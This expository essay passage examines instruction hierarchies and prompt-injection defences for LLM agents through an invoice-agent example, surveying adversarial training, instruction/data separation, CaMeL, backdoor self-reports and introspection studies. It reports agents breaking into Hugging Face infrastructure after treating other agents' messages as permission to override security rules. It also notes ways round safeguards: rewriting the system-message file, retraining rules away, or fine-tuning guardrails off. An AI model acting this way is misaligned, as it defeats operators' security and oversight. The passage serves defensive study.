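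More levels make the task harder. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) numbered each instruction and told models to follow the one with the lowest number in any conflict, with up to 12 levels in a task. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 42.7% of 853 tasks. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 33.2%. A model failed a task if it missed one instruction, and errors in the test probably made a perfect score impossible.

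A variant of this test shows how a learned level differs from Tarski's subscripts, where only the order matters. In it, the highest number took priority, and the researchers shifted the numbers slightly without changing their order. GPT-5.4's result changed between pass and fail on 16.4% of the coding tasks, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. More reasoning raised its score on these tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%.

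### Training against an attacker

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of response that score well:

1. Each task has a high-ranked rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it.
2. A second model writes a lower-ranked message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It tests the message on GPT-5-Mini and revises it several times.
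3. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times, and the program scores the answers.

The attacks get harder as GPT-5-Mini improves. A program does the scoring because a model acting as judge can be fooled. The average score across 16 varied tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but the score for conflicts between the system message and the developer's message stayed at 86%.

The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when a copy of the model also checked each response for violations. Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model worked, but people could keep trying. An attacking model trained against the finished version also got steadily better at beating it.

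Agents can fail this way without an attacker. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for information that might help them in an evaluation. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

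### Mentioning an instruction without obeying it

The invoice agent must also be able to read an instruction without following it. If an invoice contains a request to reply in capitals, the agent's summary should mention the request but not be written in capitals. Lisp's `QUOTE` guarantees this kind of separation, but quotation marks in a prompt are ordinary tokens and do not guarantee it.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, introduced a way to measure how well a model separates the two. They take a task and a text to work on, then add an unrelated question, called a *probe*, whose answer is easy to recognise. The probe appears once among the instructions and once inside the text:

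separation score = (cases where the model answers the probe among the instructions but not in the text) ÷ (all cases where it answers the probe among the instructions)

Suppose the task is to summarise an invoice and the probe asks for 7 × 8. In 80 of 100 such cases, the model answers the probe when it is given as an instruction. In 60 of those 80, it leaves the probe unanswered when it is part of the invoice. The score is then 60/80, or 75%. The other 20 cases are left out, so a model gets no credit for ignoring the probe in both places.

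One way to raise such scores is to train on the distinction. Chen and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions in which each operates on the other. For example, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message between two tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap capitals and lowercase in the system message. The model should treat the higher instruction as a function and the lower one as its input, so the correct response prints the user's message between the tags without carrying it out.

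The researchers trained two small models to prefer the correct response on 9,544 such pairs. On four benchmarks with more realistic tasks, they then measured performance under conflict as a percentage of performance without conflict. This rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, with little average change on tasks without conflicts. Some scores exceeded 100%, meaning a model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues regard this as a sign of excessive defensiveness. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

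*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the network's input instead of relying on training alone. Each token enters a network as a list of thousands of numbers called an *embedding*. In an ordinary model, the word "pay" has the same embedding in R1 as in an invoice. *ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). If embeddings had only four numbers and "pay" were (3, 1, 2, 5) in R1, it would be (−1, 3, −5, 2) in an invoice. The rotation adds no trainable parameters, and it preserves the distances between data tokens, so the model can reuse much of what it has already learned about them.

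The software around the model decides which tokens are data, so an invoice that imitates the markers of a system message is still marked as data. The model still has to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary examples that included no attacks. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 points higher than for the same models using marker tokens and a written explanation. The average success rate of attacks that hid instructions in text fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45% to 36% on another. ASIDE made no difference on average on RuLES, a test in which the user tries to make the model break its rules.

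One experiment suggests that the rotation itself is responsible. When the researchers gave instruction embeddings to a probe placed in the data, the model carried out the probe almost twice as often. ASIDE therefore marks data exactly, but training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that data, whereas a compiler rejects every program that runs something of the wrong type. The method also assumes that the software can identify in advance which text is data, and Zverev and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges, not on long conversations.

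### Levels in the code around the model

A designer can avoid relying on habit by putting the levels in ordinary code. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models and an interpreter. Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay the toner invoice in the inbox:

1. The first model sees the manager's request but not the inbox. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and pays.
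2. The second model reads the invoice and returns those two values. It has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before the payment, it checks a policy, such as a rule that account numbers must come from the supplier register.

An instruction in the invoice cannot add a step, because the program already exists when the second model reads the invoice. The invoice can still supply a false account number, which only the policy in step 3 would catch. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

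That loss is moderate, but the design works poorly when the text has to determine what the agent does next, as when the manager asks it to do whatever a supplier's email requires. Someone also has to write the policies. Zverev and colleagues note that systems like CaMeL work outside the model, so a company could combine one with ASIDE.

### Reciting rules and reporting behaviour

When asked for its limit, the invoice agent can copy "500 euros" from its prompt. It may also be able to recite rules that its developer has published. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, sets out five levels of authority, which the many-tier study lists as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude gives most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that deploy it, then to users. The constitution says this is not a strict hierarchy, because users have some protections that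 a business cannot remove.

These documents describe what developers want, and a model's ability to recite them does not show that it behaves that way. If careless retraining led the invoice agent to approve anything under 600 euros, it could still recite the 500-euro rule perfectly. A test of self-knowledge therefore needs a behaviour that no document in the prompt or training data describes.

Betley, Bao and colleagues created such behaviours in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples that showed a tendency without naming it, such as choosing the riskier of two economic options or writing insecure code. The models could then describe the tendency. For example, one trained on insecure code described the code it wrote as insecure. Models could also sometimes report whether they had a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. By default,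 however, they could not state the trigger, which a designer would need from an agent meant to report its hidden rules.

In an older experiment, *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data about them. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too, which would not happen if it were reciting a fixed description. The successes were on simple tasks.

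Anthropic tested a more direct kind of reading in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first published in October 2025. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to a concept, such as text in capitals. They then added that pattern during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the top performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

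The model sometimes reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so in those cases it could not have inferred the injection from its own answer. Its further comments are less reliable. The researchers warn that descriptions such as "overly intense" may be embellishments prompted by the question. The model may also be guessing, since the question mentions injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half the trials contain no injection, and scores separately whether it detects an injection and whether it names the right concept.

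Noticing a strong, artificial signal is also much easier than reading a rule. A payment limit encoded in the weights may not match any single pattern of activity, and it may have no effect until an invoice arrives. None of these experiments shows that a model can list the rules encoded in its weights, let alone completely.

Researchers can sometimes predict which instruction a model will follow by reading its internal activity. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts with the user. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity just before it answered predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, weighting both outcomes equally. A classifier given only the type of conflict and how each side phrased its instruction reached 80%. Koch's distinction between the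 designer's access and the agent's applies here, since nobody asked the model to make the prediction itself.

The researchers also raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts by adding a particular direction to the network's activity. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance to only 16%. Finding a signal that predicts a rule's effect therefore does not necessarily give a designer a way to revise the rule.

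### Fixed for the agent, open to its developers

A deployed model normally doesn't change its own weights, so the invoice agent cannot revise a trained rule the way it could edit a text file. Its behaviour can still drift through its memories, as it did after Tallam restored the original self-description. If a rule is wrong, the agent's developers can retrain the model. It makes sense for rules to be read-only for the agent and correctable by its developers, but training achieves this only roughly.

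A trained rule can't be corrected by editing a line of text, and changing it can affect other rules. When Guo and colleagues left out training examples meant to discourage needless refusals, the average hierarchy score rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but helpfulness in safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Even the full training, which included those examples, reduced the share of chats in which the model beat OpenAI's older o1 from 71% to 66%. After correcting one rule, the company would have to test the rest again.

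Training can also remove rules, so an agent that can start training jobs can still get around them. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against their finished version, starting from a copy of GPT-5 whose safety guardrails fine-tuning had removed.

Even perfect obedience to the hierarchy would not protect the rules, because the model cannot tell from the prompt alone who wrote the system message. If the agent can edit the file that holds this message, the model will follow whatever limit the agent has put there. A well-trained model may also ignore a legitimate correction from the finance manager if the manager can reach the agent only as an ordinary user. The company needs a protected channel for such corrections, and must use its ordinary access controls to limit who can write to it.

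### Learned levels or enforced levels

The case for learned levels starts with rules that no program can check. Code can compare an amount with 500, but it cannot reliably tell whether a supplier's friendly email is trying to talk the agent out of asking the manager. Models have improved quickly at such judgements, and the improvement carries over to new situations. Guo and colleagues trained a model only on rules that a program could score, yet with a safety policy in the system message, it gave unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original model.

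The case for outside enforcement rests on attackers being able to keep trying. Attacks on Guo and colleagues' trained model rarely succeeded on a single attempt, but they could be repeated. An agent that opens thousands of invoices gives outsiders many attempts, and one success may be enough to empty an account. If the bank rejects any unsigned payment over 500 euros, repeated attempts don't make such a payment more likely to go through.

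This argument works only if "outside" means ordinary code. Guo and colleagues also tried safeguards that used prompts or a second copy of their trained model. These helped little on fixed tests and sometimes made the results worse, although the copy that checked responses did slow down an attacker that kept adapting. A second model also relies on learned habits, and it may share the first one's weaknesses.

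Ordinary code can enforce R2 and R5, but training is the better tool for a rule such as "ask the manager if an invoice looks suspicious", which no program can fully check. For rules like that, the company depends on the model's habits and on people who regularly review a sample of its decisions.
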